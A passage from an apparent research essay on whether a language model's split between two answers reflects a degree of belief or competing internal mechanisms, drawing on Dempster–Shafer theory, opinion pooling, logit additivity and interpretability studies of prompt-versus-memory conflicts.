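Levi's set resembles the two certain clerks in that the disagreement remains when the choice is made. But someone in Levi's position suspends judgment between the functions, whereas neither clerk suspends judgment, and the coin is not an attitude. A wide range of credences also does not show what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it or because different pieces favour different hypotheses. Credences from 0.1 to 0.9 would suit a person with no evidence about Marlow and also a person with two excellent sources that contradict each other.

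### Ignorance and conflict as separate quantities

Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, does separate these two people. It spreads a total of 1, called mass, over sets of answers as well as over single answers. Mass on the set "Alder or Birch" supports neither university over the other. Someone who knows only that Marlow attended one of the two puts all the mass there:

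m(Alder) = 0, m(Birch) = 0, m(Alder or Birch) = 1

Now take two independent sources. One puts 0.9 on Alder and leaves 0.1 on "Alder or Birch". The other puts 0.9 on Birch and leaves 0.1 on "Alder or Birch". Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and gives each product to whatever the two sets have in common:

| | Birch (0.9) | Alder or Birch (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
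| **Alder (0.9)** | Nothing in common: 0.81 | Alder: 0.09 |
| **Alder or Birch (0.1)** | Birch: 0.09 | Alder or Birch: 0.01 |

The 0.81 in the top left corner is the degree of conflict, which the theory writes as κ. The rule then discards it and divides the other products by what remains, 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This gives:

m(Alder) = 0.09 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.474
m(Birch) = 0.09 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.474
m(Alder or Birch) = 0.01 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.053

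A person needs ordinary probabilities to place a bet, and a common way to get them is to divide the mass of each set equally among its members. Total ignorance then gives each university 0.5. The contradictory sources give the same result, because each university gets 0.474 plus half of 0.053. If the second source is slightly weaker, with 0.854 on Birch instead of 0.9, the result is the running example's 60/40 split, with a conflict of 0.77.

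In the ignorant case, Alder's probability could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. After Dempster's rule combines the contradictory sources and discards their conflict, that probability lies between 0.474 and 0.526 (the mass on Alder alone, and that mass plus the uncommitted part). The range is narrow, as it would be for someone who knew that a fair coin had decided Marlow's university. A researcher who kept only the final masses would mistake strong disagreement for well-informed doubt, so researchers need to record κ as well.

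κ is not sufficient either. Two sources that each put 0.5 on Alder and 0.5 on Birch agree, but half of the products pair Alder with Birch, so κ is 0.5. It therefore mixes disagreement between sources with doubt within each one. Separating the two requires another check, of how committed each source is.

### Lack of knowledge and inherent randomness

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that would remain however much data there was. For example, tossing a biased coin more times reveals its bias, but the result of the next toss is still random.

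A common way to measure the two parts needs several models that all fit the data:

total uncertainty = entropy of the models' average distribution
aleatoric part = average of the models' own entropies
epistemic part = the difference between them

If one model gives Alder 99% and another gives it 1%, their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and the difference, 0.92 bits, is the epistemic part. If both models give 50%, the epistemic part is zero. With a single trained model, the average is the model's own distribution, so the epistemic part is always zero, whatever mechanisms the model contains. The method then classes all of the model's uncertainty about where Marlow studied as inherent randomness, although the answer is a settled fact.

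The labels also depend on what the model is supposed to predict. If 60% of relevant texts continue with "Alder", the next word varies, and more text of the same kind would not change the remaining 40%. For someone who wants to know where Marlow studied, the same 40% reflects missing knowledge. Neither label fits well when two mechanisms strongly favor different answers. More copies of both biographies would strengthen both mechanisms without resolving the conflict, but one reliable record could settle it.

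Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, avoid the two standard terms because researchers still dispute how they apply to language models. They call uncertainty first-order when it arises because a question has more than one correct answer. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, which England and Wales hosted together. They call all other uncertainty second-order. This separates ambiguity from ignorance and conflict but puts ignorance and conflict in the same category, so a model with no record of Marlow and a model with two contradictory records would both have second-order uncertainty.

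### Attempts to measure the difference

The simplest method is to ask the model how uncertain it is. Yang, Muandet and colleagues had models state a lowest plausible and a highest defensible probability for each answer, then subtracted the sum of the lowest values from 1. A model that gives both universities a range of 0.45 to 0.55 scores 0.1, and one that gives both 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.8. To test the scores, they showed models word puzzles with a hidden rule (APPLE becomes BQQMF when each letter moves forward by one) and randomly put some letters of the solutions in lower case. The grading ignored case, so this noise made more outputs acceptable without making the rule harder to know. As the noise increased, ordinary single-number uncertainty scores rose, while the interval scores stayed flat, as they should if they measure ignorance and not ambiguity. But the model still writes the intervals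 itself, and a wide interval doesn't show whether the model has no record of the answer or two conflicting ones.

Manchingal and colleagues compare several models instead. They train five adapters (small sets of extra weights) on top of one language model, varying the training settings and resampling the data. An answer's lower and upper bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities the five resulting models give it. The system commits to an answer only if its lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every alternative. When tested with Google's Gemma-2-9B on questions about a passage, the system committed to an answer on 47.6% of questions, but on only 3.6% after the researchers swapped in the wrong passage.

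Manchingal and colleagues attribute that drop to the adapters spreading their probability over many answers that the system never wrote out, which looks more like ignorance than conflict. The adapters also often disagreed about trivial things, such as whether to begin with "Special" or "special". Even a preference for different answers among five adapters doesn't show that any one of them contains rival mechanisms, so the drop should not be read as a measure of conflict. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a single model that assigns Dempster–Shafer beliefs to sets of tokens rather than ordinary probabilities to single tokens, but this requires a different kind of output from that of a standard model.

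In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure conflict and ignorance within a single ordinary network. They studied four models that answer questions about images, and treated each number entering a layer's final calculation as evidence for or against each of the layer's outputs. Their conflict score is high when the same output has both strong support and strong opposition. Their ignorance score is high when the opposing evidence is weak. Ignorance tended to fall and conflict to rise from the early layers to the late ones.

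Each score was also better at detecting a different kind of error. Huang and colleagues report how reliably each score ranks a faulty answer above a sound one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For hallucinations, such as describing an object that is not in the picture, conflict averaged 0.761 and ignorance 0.657. For images unlike the training data, ignorance scored higher, at 0.948 against 0.894. This pattern did not hold for every model; in InternVL2.5-8B, ignorance scored 0.768 on hallucinations and conflict 0.611.

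Huang and colleagues also use "conflict" more broadly than the three-condition definition does. They measure support and opposition for a single output rather than competition between two answers, and their method adds up small pieces of evidence before comparing the totals. Many components with weak effects could therefore score as high as two with strong, opposing effects. The rise with depth shows that opposing contributions build up inside these networks, but it does not show whether any separable mechanism strongly supports one answer.

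### Probes for conflict

If a network registers a clash, a probe might find it in the network's internal numbers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sets of documents that contradicted each other and matching sets that did not. For most of the six kinds of contradiction they tested, simple probes in the middle and late layers told the two kinds of set apart with scores above 0.85 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

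The model made poor use of this information. One of the six kinds consisted of documents about different people or things with the same name, where a good summary should cover each of them. With about three documents per question, an even share would have been roughly a third, but the first document accounted for 69% of the documents' measured influence on the summary. On questions where the documents gave facts from different dates, the model was right only 19.5% of the time. When Yang, Liu and colleagues shifted the model's internal state toward the average of the states that each document produced alone, accuracy rose to 38.7%.

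These probes show less than their scores suggest. Contradictory documents differ from consistent ones in their wording, so a probe can succeed by detecting the contradiction in the text, whether or not two mechanisms are competing over the answer. Counting shared names as a kind of conflict also makes conflict harder to separate from ambiguity. A high score on documents with shared names shows that the network distinguishes them from consistent documents, but the network may still not distinguish two people called Marlow from contradictory accounts of one Marlow.

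*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) studied clashes between a prompt and what a model had learned in training, such as a prompt stating that a Python function no longer works when the model had learned to use it. Probes predicted whether the answer would follow the prompt or the training. Predicting which one wins is a different task from detecting that they conflict. The probes did well on the type of task they were trained on. When they were trained on questions about capitals and Olympic champions and tested on programming, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) in most layers. It peaked at 80.65% in the largest of the three models, but picking the best of many layers inflates the result.

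In all of these experiments, the prompt contained at least one side of the contradiction. Marlow's two universities would both come from the training data, and nothing in the prompt "Tessa Marlow studied at the University of" indicates a contradiction. A suitable probe would have to distinguish people with two contradictory biographies in the training data from people with none, using only prompts on which the model splits its probability evenly. It would also have to work for people and kinds of fact that it was not trained on.

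## How separate contributions combine into one probability

Suppose one mechanism in the network favours "Alder" and another favours "Birch". The output probabilities can be very different depending on whether the network averages the two mechanisms' probabilities or adds their logits. A transformer's last step adds logits, so a 60% probability for "Alder" does not mean that a mechanism for "Alder" has 60% of the weight, although it could if the network averaged probabilities.

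### Averaging probabilities

The office with two certain clerks averages. If a weighted coin sends 60% of callers to the clerk who says "Alder" and the rest to the clerk who says "Birch", callers hear "Alder" 60% of the time. Statisticians call this kind of combination a linear pool, or a mixture:

probability of Alder = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two sources give Alder, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. For the clerks, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so the result is w₁, and the office's 60% is the weight of one source. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) describes a mixture as first choosing one of its models and then letting that model generate the data, so the clerk who isn't chosen has no effect on the call.

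An average can't be higher than the highest probability in it, so two clerks who are each 80% sure of Alder still give 80% together. Sometimes that is clearly too cautious. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under Bed 1, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the other two 49.98% each. Another expert does the same with Bed 2. Together they have nearly ruled out Beds 1 and 2, yet averaging their forecasts gives Bed 3 only 49.98%.

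### Multiplying probabilities

A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

probability of Alder = (p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂) ÷ (the same product for Alder + the same product for Birch)

This gives Bed 3 about 95% when each weight is one half and 99.8% when each weight is 1. Hinton studied the version in which every weight is 1 and called it a product of experts.

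Hinton also describes a slow way to draw answers from such a product. Every expert picks an answer independently, and if the answers differ, they all start again. Suppose two clerks are each 80% sure of Alder. Both pick Alder in 64% of rounds and Birch in 4%, and in the other 32% they disagree and try again. Alder is therefore chosen in 64 ÷ 68, or 94%, of the rounds that produce an answer. A mixture of the same two clerks would give Alder a probability of 80%.

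### Why adding logits multiplies probabilities

The exponential function in softmax turns sums into products, because e^(a + b) = e^a × e^b. Suppose each token's logit is the sum of two contributions, a from one part of the network and b from another. The token's final probability is then proportional to e^a × e^b. Applying softmax to each part's contributions separately would give the token a probability proportional to e^a for one part and e^b for the other. The final distribution is therefore the product of the two separate distributions, rescaled to add up to 1, which Hinton called a product of experts.

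With only two possible answers, the same calculation is easier in log-odds, because the contributions add. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.386. Two such contributions add up to 2.773, which is odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves the result for attention heads and works through an example in which a toy transformer with two heads and a six-token vocabulary completes "The quick brown". One head adds 1.5 to the logit of "fox", and the other adds 0.6 to the logit of "dog". The first head alone would give "fox" a probability of 47.3%, and the second alone would give "dog" 26.7%. Adding their logits gives 43.5% for "fox" and 17.7% for "dog", and no weighted average of the two heads' distributions produces both figures.

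The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers the attention heads of a single-layer network, where the contributions add up exactly to the logits. Karpowicz does not assume the same exact sum for larger networks, which usually normalise the final vector before computing logits. Each head also only adds a vector, and the researcher calculates the head's "distribution" from it.

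In a common design called mixture of experts, a small network called a router selects a few subnetworks, the experts, to process each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) gives the layer's output as a weighted sum of the vectors that the selected experts produce, not a mixture of probability distributions, as the name might suggest. That sum is added to the residual stream like any other contribution, so the experts' direct effects on the logits also add.

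### One output from different contributions

Two hypothetical networks both give Alder a probability of 60%. In each, two mechanisms contribute to the log-odds of Alder over Birch, and the rest of the network favours neither university.

| Contributions to the log-odds | Total | Alder | Alder without the first | Alder without the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 and −2.595 | 0.405 | 60% | 7% | 95% |
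| +0.2 and +0.205 | 0.405 | 60% | 55% | 55% |

In the first network, one mechanism strongly favours Alder and the other strongly favours Birch. Each would give its own university more than 90% if the other were absent. In the second network, both mechanisms slightly favour Alder, and removing either one barely changes the answer. Nothing in that network favours Birch, which gets 40% only because the combined push towards Alder is weak.

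Neither network has a part with 60% of the weight. In the first, the mechanism for Alder supplies 3.0 of a combined push of 5.595, or 54%. With the earlier contributions of +6 and −5.595, its share would be 52%. Mixing the two mechanisms equally would give Alder 51% in the first network and 55% in the second.

Under Hinton's sampling procedure, the two mechanisms in each network would draw answers independently and redraw until they agreed. The first network's pair would agree in only 11% of rounds, and the second's in 51%. Softmax removes this difference from the output when it divides by the total, just as Dempster's rule discards the degree of conflict when it rescales the remaining masses.

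Adding contributions also makes a near-even split between strong mechanisms fragile. In the clerks' office, the coin alone determines the split, so it stays the same if both clerks become even more certain. In the first network, doubling both contributions doubles the total to 0.81 and raises the probability of Alder from 60% to 69%. Raising only the first contribution from 3.0 to 4.0 instead moves it to 80%. Two strong mechanisms would rarely balance this closely by chance, but pretraining can produce the balance. If "Alder" appears in 60% of the relevant texts, any total other than 0.405 predicts those texts less well, and training will tend to correct it.

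### Evidence also adds

A person who reasons correctly from evidence adds log-odds too. By Bayes' rule, the odds of Alder over Birch after seeing a piece of evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

ratio = probability of the evidence if she studied at Alder ÷ probability of the evidence if she studied at Birch

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds afterwards = log-odds beforehand + logarithm of the ratio

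The statistician I. J. Good called that last term the weight of evidence, and in his survey *Weight of Evidence* he ranked the topic as almost as important as probability itself. If several pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is fixed, their weights add. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a person starts with even odds that Betty is coming to pick them up. Each +1 of weight doubles the odds, and clues worth −1, +2 and +1 add up to +2. The odds are then 4 to 1, so the person should be 80% confident that she is coming.

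Suppose a biographer has no initial preference between Alder and Birch and finds two documents. One is a photograph of Marlow at an Alder graduation, which is 20 times as probable if she studied there. Its weight is the logarithm of 20, about +3.0. The other is a Birch library card in her name, which is 13.4 times as probable if she studied at Birch, so its weight is −2.595. The biographer's credence in Alder should be 60%. If the biographer had found only the library card, it should be 7%.

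These contributions are the same as those in the network with two committed mechanisms, but the biographer clearly has a credence, and it takes both documents into account. So a researcher who finds that a model's log-odds are the sum of a large positive term and a large negative one has not shown that the model lacks a degree of belief. The terms could come from two pieces of evidence or from two competing mechanisms. Finding that contributions add is equally weak evidence that the model has a degree of belief, because the logits of two mechanisms add whether or not either responds to evidence.

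### When adding counts the same thing twice

Adding contributions gives the right answer only if they carry separate information. Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. Two experts have each seen one earlier toss land heads, so each estimates a two-thirds chance that tomorrow's toss will land heads. The best combined estimate is still two thirds if they saw the same toss, but three quarters if they saw different ones.

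Adding their log-odds would give four fifths in either case. This is too high even for different tosses, because both tosses give information about tomorrow only through the same unknown bias, so that information overlaps.

The same overlap could inflate a model's confidence. Karpowicz points out that if every part of a network uses the same evidence, adding their logits counts it once for each part. Suppose five heads retrieve the same sentence about Marlow, and the sentence justifies odds of 3 to 2 for Alder. If each head contributes the full log-odds of 0.405, Alder's probability comes to 88%, although the evidence supports only 60%.

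People who combine expert forecasts have long faced this problem. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed a literature that was already large. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), Dietrich and List argue that a linear pool can be defended as a procedure but not on epistemic grounds. Forms of multiplication can be defended epistemically, and the choice between them depends on whether people's opinions rest on shared or private information. Forecasters usually have some of both. Neyman cites a study in which giving each of m experts a weight of 2/m worked well. With ten experts, each gets a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.1 in an average and 1 in a full product.

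A transformer always adds logits with a weight of 1, but this does not determine whether it counts evidence too often, because training sets the size of each contribution as well as its direction. The five heads could each learn to contribute a fifth of 0.405, which would make the total right. Hinton observes that experts trained separately need their distributions raised to a fractional power before they are multiplied, which amounts to shrinking their logits. Parts of one network learn together, so training can do the shrinking. Finding out whether it did requires measuring how often answers with a given probability are correct, because the architecture does not determine this.

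### An experiment on additivity

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested whether two influences on a real model add in log-odds. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Each set of questions concerned one trait or outlook, such as the belief that life has no meaning.

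They influenced the answers in two ways. They put up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt, with answers that fitted the outlook. They also used activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal numbers to push it towards or away from a concept. They obtained the vector by subtracting the model's average internal state on one set of prompts from its average state on a contrasting set. Their formula for the combined effect is:

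log-odds of an answer that fits the outlook = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here m is the strength of the added vector, N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds without examples or steering. The exponent makes each additional example count less than the one before. The researchers fitted b and the other three constants to data from some steering strengths, then used the formula to predict the model's probabilities at others. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five outlooks.

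Bigelow and colleagues interpret the sum as the model's updated degree of belief in a concept. Steering changes the prior probability, and examples supply evidence. The close fit supports additivity in a model of realistic size, but it supports this interpretation much less, because the conflict reading predicts the same curve. If the examples strengthen one mechanism while the steering vector strengthens another, their effects on the log-odds will still add. The formula also sets the probability of the answer equal to the model's belief in the concept, so Bigelow and colleagues assume the link between output and belief without testing it.

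The result also applies only to choices between two alternatives, and it breaks down when the added vector is too large. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses, and an average can hide how each response came about. If a model gave "Yes" a probability of 99% on six prompts out of ten and 1% on the other four, the average would be about 60%, even though the model strongly favored one answer on every prompt.

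### Can a split be both conflict and credence?

The biographer's two documents suggest that large opposing contributions are compatible with a degree of belief. Someone who thinks that conflict rules out credence could argue as follows:

1. If the 60% on "Alder" expresses a credence, then some state that shapes the answer must represent Alder as moderately likely.
2. When the split comes from conflict, the only states that shape the answer are the two mechanisms.
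3. Both mechanisms are committed, so neither represents Alder as moderately likely.
4. Therefore, a split that comes from conflict does not express a credence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is doubtful. The network also contains the sum of the two contributions, which softmax turns into 60%. A degree of belief could belong to the sum without belonging to either part. The biographer's 60% likewise reflects the combined evidence, since the photograph alone supports 95% and the library card alone 7%.

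The combined distribution can also be confident when each mechanism is uncertain. Hinton notes that a product of experts can fit the data well even if each expert puts much of its probability on wrong answers, provided that the wrong answers differ between experts. Suppose one mechanism gives Alder and Cedar 49% each and Birch 2%, while another gives Alder and Birch 49% each and Cedar 2%. Multiplying these probabilities and renormalizing gives Alder 92%, a confidence that neither mechanism shows on its own.

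A defender of the argument can answer that a sum is not enough for a belief, since every pair of opposing influences has a total. Two teams pulling on a rope produce a net force that moves the rope, but that force is not an opinion about which team deserves to win. Supporters of the reply need to explain what makes a total a credence rather than just a net force.

One requirement is that each contribution's size reflect how reliable its source is. The biographer gives the photograph a weight of 3.0 because the photograph is 20 times as probable if Marlow studied at Alder. Suppose a model's mechanism for Alder contributes 3.0 because many websites copied one careless biography, which justifies only 0.405. If the contribution for Birch is accurate, the total should be −2.19, and the model should give Alder about 10% instead of 60%.

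An error like this need not stop the total from being a credence. People also overrate repeated claims, and we still say they have credences, though poor ones. But if the sizes of the contributions had nothing to do with evidence, for example if one were larger merely because "Alder" is a common word, we would have little reason to treat the total as a credence about Marlow.

The system must also be able to use the total for more than picking the next word. The biographer can use her 60% to decide whether to order a plaque, how much to bet, or whether to keep searching the archives. A net force has no such range of effects. This is Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use for beliefs, applied to the total rather than to a single mechanism.

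Whether a transformer can use the total depends on when the total forms. If both mechanisms write to the residual stream in the middle layers, later layers can respond to their sum, as in the plaque example. If one of them writes only in the last layer, the total is complete only after every layer has finished, when the model has only to compute the logits and pick a token. The next step receives the word "Alder" and can use the earlier layers' partial sums, but it can't access the full total.

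The argument therefore doesn't show that conflict between mechanisms rules out credence, because the two can coexist. Whether they do in a particular model depends on how well the mechanisms' contributions track reliability and on whether the model uses their total. Only experiments on what models say and decide can settle these two questions.

### The limits of dividing up a logit

All these calculations assume that researchers can divide the log-odds into separate amounts and predict the result of removing one. Logit attribution, which assigns each part of a network a share of a token's logit, allows this only approximately, and its results are easy to misread.

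A large contribution to one logit may not affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. A head that adds 5.0 to the logit of every token has no effect, though it would look like strong support for "Alder" to anyone who examined only that logit. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring the head's contribution to the difference between the two logits, which is 0.2 if it adds 5.0 to "Alder" and 4.8 to "Birch". However, a head that raises both universities equally and leaves other words alone contributes nothing to this difference, even though it may be the reason the model outputs either university at all.

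The size of a conflict also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between parts. Karpowicz observes that merging two parts into one changes the list of contributions but not the output, and that any measure unaffected by such merging can depend only on the output. If a researcher treats the mechanisms contributing +3.0 and −2.595 as one part, that part contributes +0.405 and no conflict appears. A researcher can also split a single contribution of +0.2 into +3.2 and −3.0, which creates an apparent conflict. Any measure that detects conflict inside the network therefore depends on how the researcher divides it, so the researcher needs independent grounds for each boundary, as with the fifty-member committee.

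Normalisation also makes each part's effect depend on all the others, because most transformers rescale the final vector by its overall size before computing logits. Suppose the network divides by 2, turning raw contributions of +6.0 and −5.19 into +3.0 and −2.595. If removing the first mechanism shrinks the vector so that the network now divides by 1.5, the remaining contribution becomes −3.46. Alder's probability then falls to 3%, whereas subtracting +3.0 would have predicted 7%.

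Herbst and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to replace the normalisation with a linear approximation around the vector the network produced. This makes the contributions approximately additive. But the approximation is most reliable for small changes, and less so for large ones such as removing a committed mechanism.

When one part of the network is removed, the remaining parts may also change what they do. Logit attribution measures what each part writes on a normal run, but later layers read the running sum and can respond when something is missing from it. For example, a backup head might contribute nothing while the mechanism for Alder is active but add 2.0 to Alder's log-odds when that mechanism is removed. The removal would then leave log-odds of −0.595, and Alder would keep 36% of the probability instead of the 7% predicted from attribution. An experimenter who looked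 only at this result would wrongly conclude that the mechanism was weak, because the backup head had made up for most of its contribution.

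## What has been found inside models that hold rival answers

Several research groups have looked inside models for mechanisms that support rival answers. Most gave a model a prompt containing a false statement that contradicted what the model had learned in training. One group trained models on contradictory facts, as in the Marlow example. All of them used open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards.

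### How researchers measure and change a network

Logit attribution needs only one ordinary run of the model. A researcher applies the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits to the vector from a single attention head. The result is the amount that head adds to each token's logit. If a head adds 2.1 to "Alder" and 0.3 to "Birch", it raises the log-odds of Alder over Birch by 1.8. These amounts are approximate and leave out the head's effects through later layers.

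The logit lens applies the same matrix to the whole residual stream partway through the network. This gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer, so researchers can follow a split from layer to layer. The method is less reliable in early layers.

To ablate a head, the researcher sets its output to zero, reruns the model and records the new probabilities, which include the effect of any backup heads that respond. Multiplying the head's output by 5 amplifies it. Multiplying it by a negative number makes the head push the opposite way, which is a stronger change than removing it.

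Activation patching replaces a head's output with one from another run. Suppose a second fictional person, Owen Hale, has a single biography that puts him at Alder. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about Hale and saves one head's output at the last word. She then runs the Marlow prompt, overwrites that head's output with the saved one and lets the later layers recompute. If Alder's probability rises from 60% to 90%, the head carries information that affects the choice. But the saved output also carries details about Hale, which can disturb the result. Cross-model patching avoids this problem. The researcher trains a second copy of the model without the Birch biography, runs the Marlow prompt through both copies and transfers outputs from the second copy to the original.

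Patching can also mislead about what a head does, as Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) point out in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. If a head brings the contradiction into the network, replacing its output with a clean one removes the contradiction. The answer then improves, so the head appears to help settle conflicts when it only passed one on.

### The prompt against memory

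*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The 62,992 prompts paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries. Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, gave the capital it had memorised 43% of the time and the one in the prompt 26% of the time.

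Logit attribution across the model's 384 attention heads identified one in layer 15 that consistently favoured the memorised capital. On 100 prompts where the model had originally given that capital, multiplying the head's values by −0.7 switched the answer to the city in the prompt in 86% of cases. On the full set of prompts, the city in the prompt rose to 86.2% of answers and the memorised capital fell to 4%.

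The very large effect of this one head does not show that the model stores its knowledge of capitals there. The multiplier reversed the head's contribution rather than removing it, so the result does not show what the rest of the network would answer without the head. Amplifying the head had a much smaller effect than reversing it, raising the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that feed-forward blocks, which earlier research had linked to stored facts, may limit what a change to attention can achieve. The head also promoted geographical words in general. When Yu and colleagues applied the same multiplier to CounterFact, a collection of facts from many fields, each paired with a false alternative, both the true and the false answers became less common.

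Their results also bear on whether contributions track evidence. The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the model gave its memorised capital. The model was also less likely to accept a city from the prompt if that city, like Beijing, was common in the training text. Although frequency is only a stand-in for reliability, this is roughly how a sensible reader would behave, since someone who knows Beijing well has more reason to doubt that it is the capital of Poland.

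*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, on 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer 96% of the time. Two attention heads in its last two layers supplied about 70% of the contributions that favoured the true answer over the false one.

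Unexpectedly, both heads attended mainly to the word "Google" and lowered its logit, and they did little to raise the logit of "Apple". Ortu and colleagues then made each head's attention weight on the false answer in the prompt five times larger. This changed two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values and raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%. When they removed the two heads from GPT-2, its share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

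### What two replications limit

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated this work in 2025. Both reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia and found that the results depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that the true answer was GPT-2's top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that each model knew. After filtering out the other prompts, the replication still found a large effect, with true answers rising from 5% to 46%. The effect was much smaller in the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off its strongest head for the false answer, or amplifying its two strongest heads for the true one, raised true answers only from 15% to about 22%. Either the larger model relies on many heads for this, or attribution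 fails to find the ones that matter.

Changing the prompt's wording had as much effect as changing the attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 gave the true answer in about half of the cases without any intervention. Much of the support for "Google" therefore came from a tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way. That tendency competes with the model's memory to determine the next word, but it is hard to see as a belief about who developed the iPhone.

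The prompt also often contained a hint to the true answer, as a question about the maker of the Nintendo DS Lite does. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found such hints in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. With the two heads amplified tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of the prompts with a hint and 23% of those without one. In 45% of the prompts without a hint, it gave neither answer. Making "Google" less likely evidently means that the model's answer has to come from elsewhere, and sometimes the result isn't useful.

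### Is a head that only lowers one answer committed to the other?

The two heads suppress copying from the prompt, whether or not the copied word is right. Campregher and colleagues tested what the heads respond to by making the statement in the prompt true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Amplifying the heads should not reduce accuracy on such prompts if they suppress only falsehoods, but the share of correct answers fell below 90% when the attention weights were multiplied by 5, and below 70% when they were multiplied by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a multiplier of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

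Such a head is not committed to an answer, since a committed mechanism would give its own answer nearly all the probability. Suppose the head lowers the logit of "Google" by 1.13, the average for one of the two GPT-2 heads, and leaves every other logit unchanged. If we compare only the two companies, this has the same effect as raising the logit of "Apple" by 1.13, and the head alone would give "Apple" 76% of the probability that the two share. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and across all of them the head alone would give "Apple" a probability of about one in 50,000, the same as every other token except "Google".

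Most of these studies measure log-odds, which don't show this distinction. A contribution of +3.0 to the log-odds of Alder over Birch could come from a mechanism that raises the "Alder" logit by 3.0 or from one that lowers the "Birch" logit by 3.0. If an experimenter ablates everything else that bears on Marlow, the first mechanism still favours Alder over every other university, while the second only makes Birch less likely. Two mechanisms that each lower a different name could balance at 50/50 without either supporting any university. To show a conflict between mechanisms that each support an answer, researchers therefore have to report the two logits separately or show what the model answers after the ablation.

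The suppressing heads do not settle the conflict either, because they lower the probability of a true statement as readily as that of a false one. This result applies to these heads, not to every component that favors the memorized answer, and a larger group that included heads for recalling "Apple" might still be committed to it.

Which answer a head favours can also depend on the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, one head favoured the prompt's answer when the answers were places and the memorised answer when they were languages. It often had a large effect on single prompts, but its average contribution over the whole dataset was close to zero. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a similar 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that heads for the prompt and heads for memory could switch roles after a slight change in the conflict. Researchers therefore can't assume that a head that favours "Alder" on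 one prompt will do so on the next.

### One wrong example among several right ones

Jiao and colleagues put the whole contradiction in the prompt. They gave two Qwen3 and two Llama models puzzles with examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", where the model has to work out that the question mark means addition. They then changed one example to fit subtraction or multiplication. Across these puzzles and a similar task with invented words, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, 81% of the wrong answers followed the false example.

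Probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed almost no preference between them there, and then the probabilities of both rose together near the final layers. In the last layer Jiao and colleagues show, the right rule had a probability of 0.532 and the wrong one 0.000 when all the examples agreed. When one of the four examples was false, the probabilities were 0.393 and 0.221.

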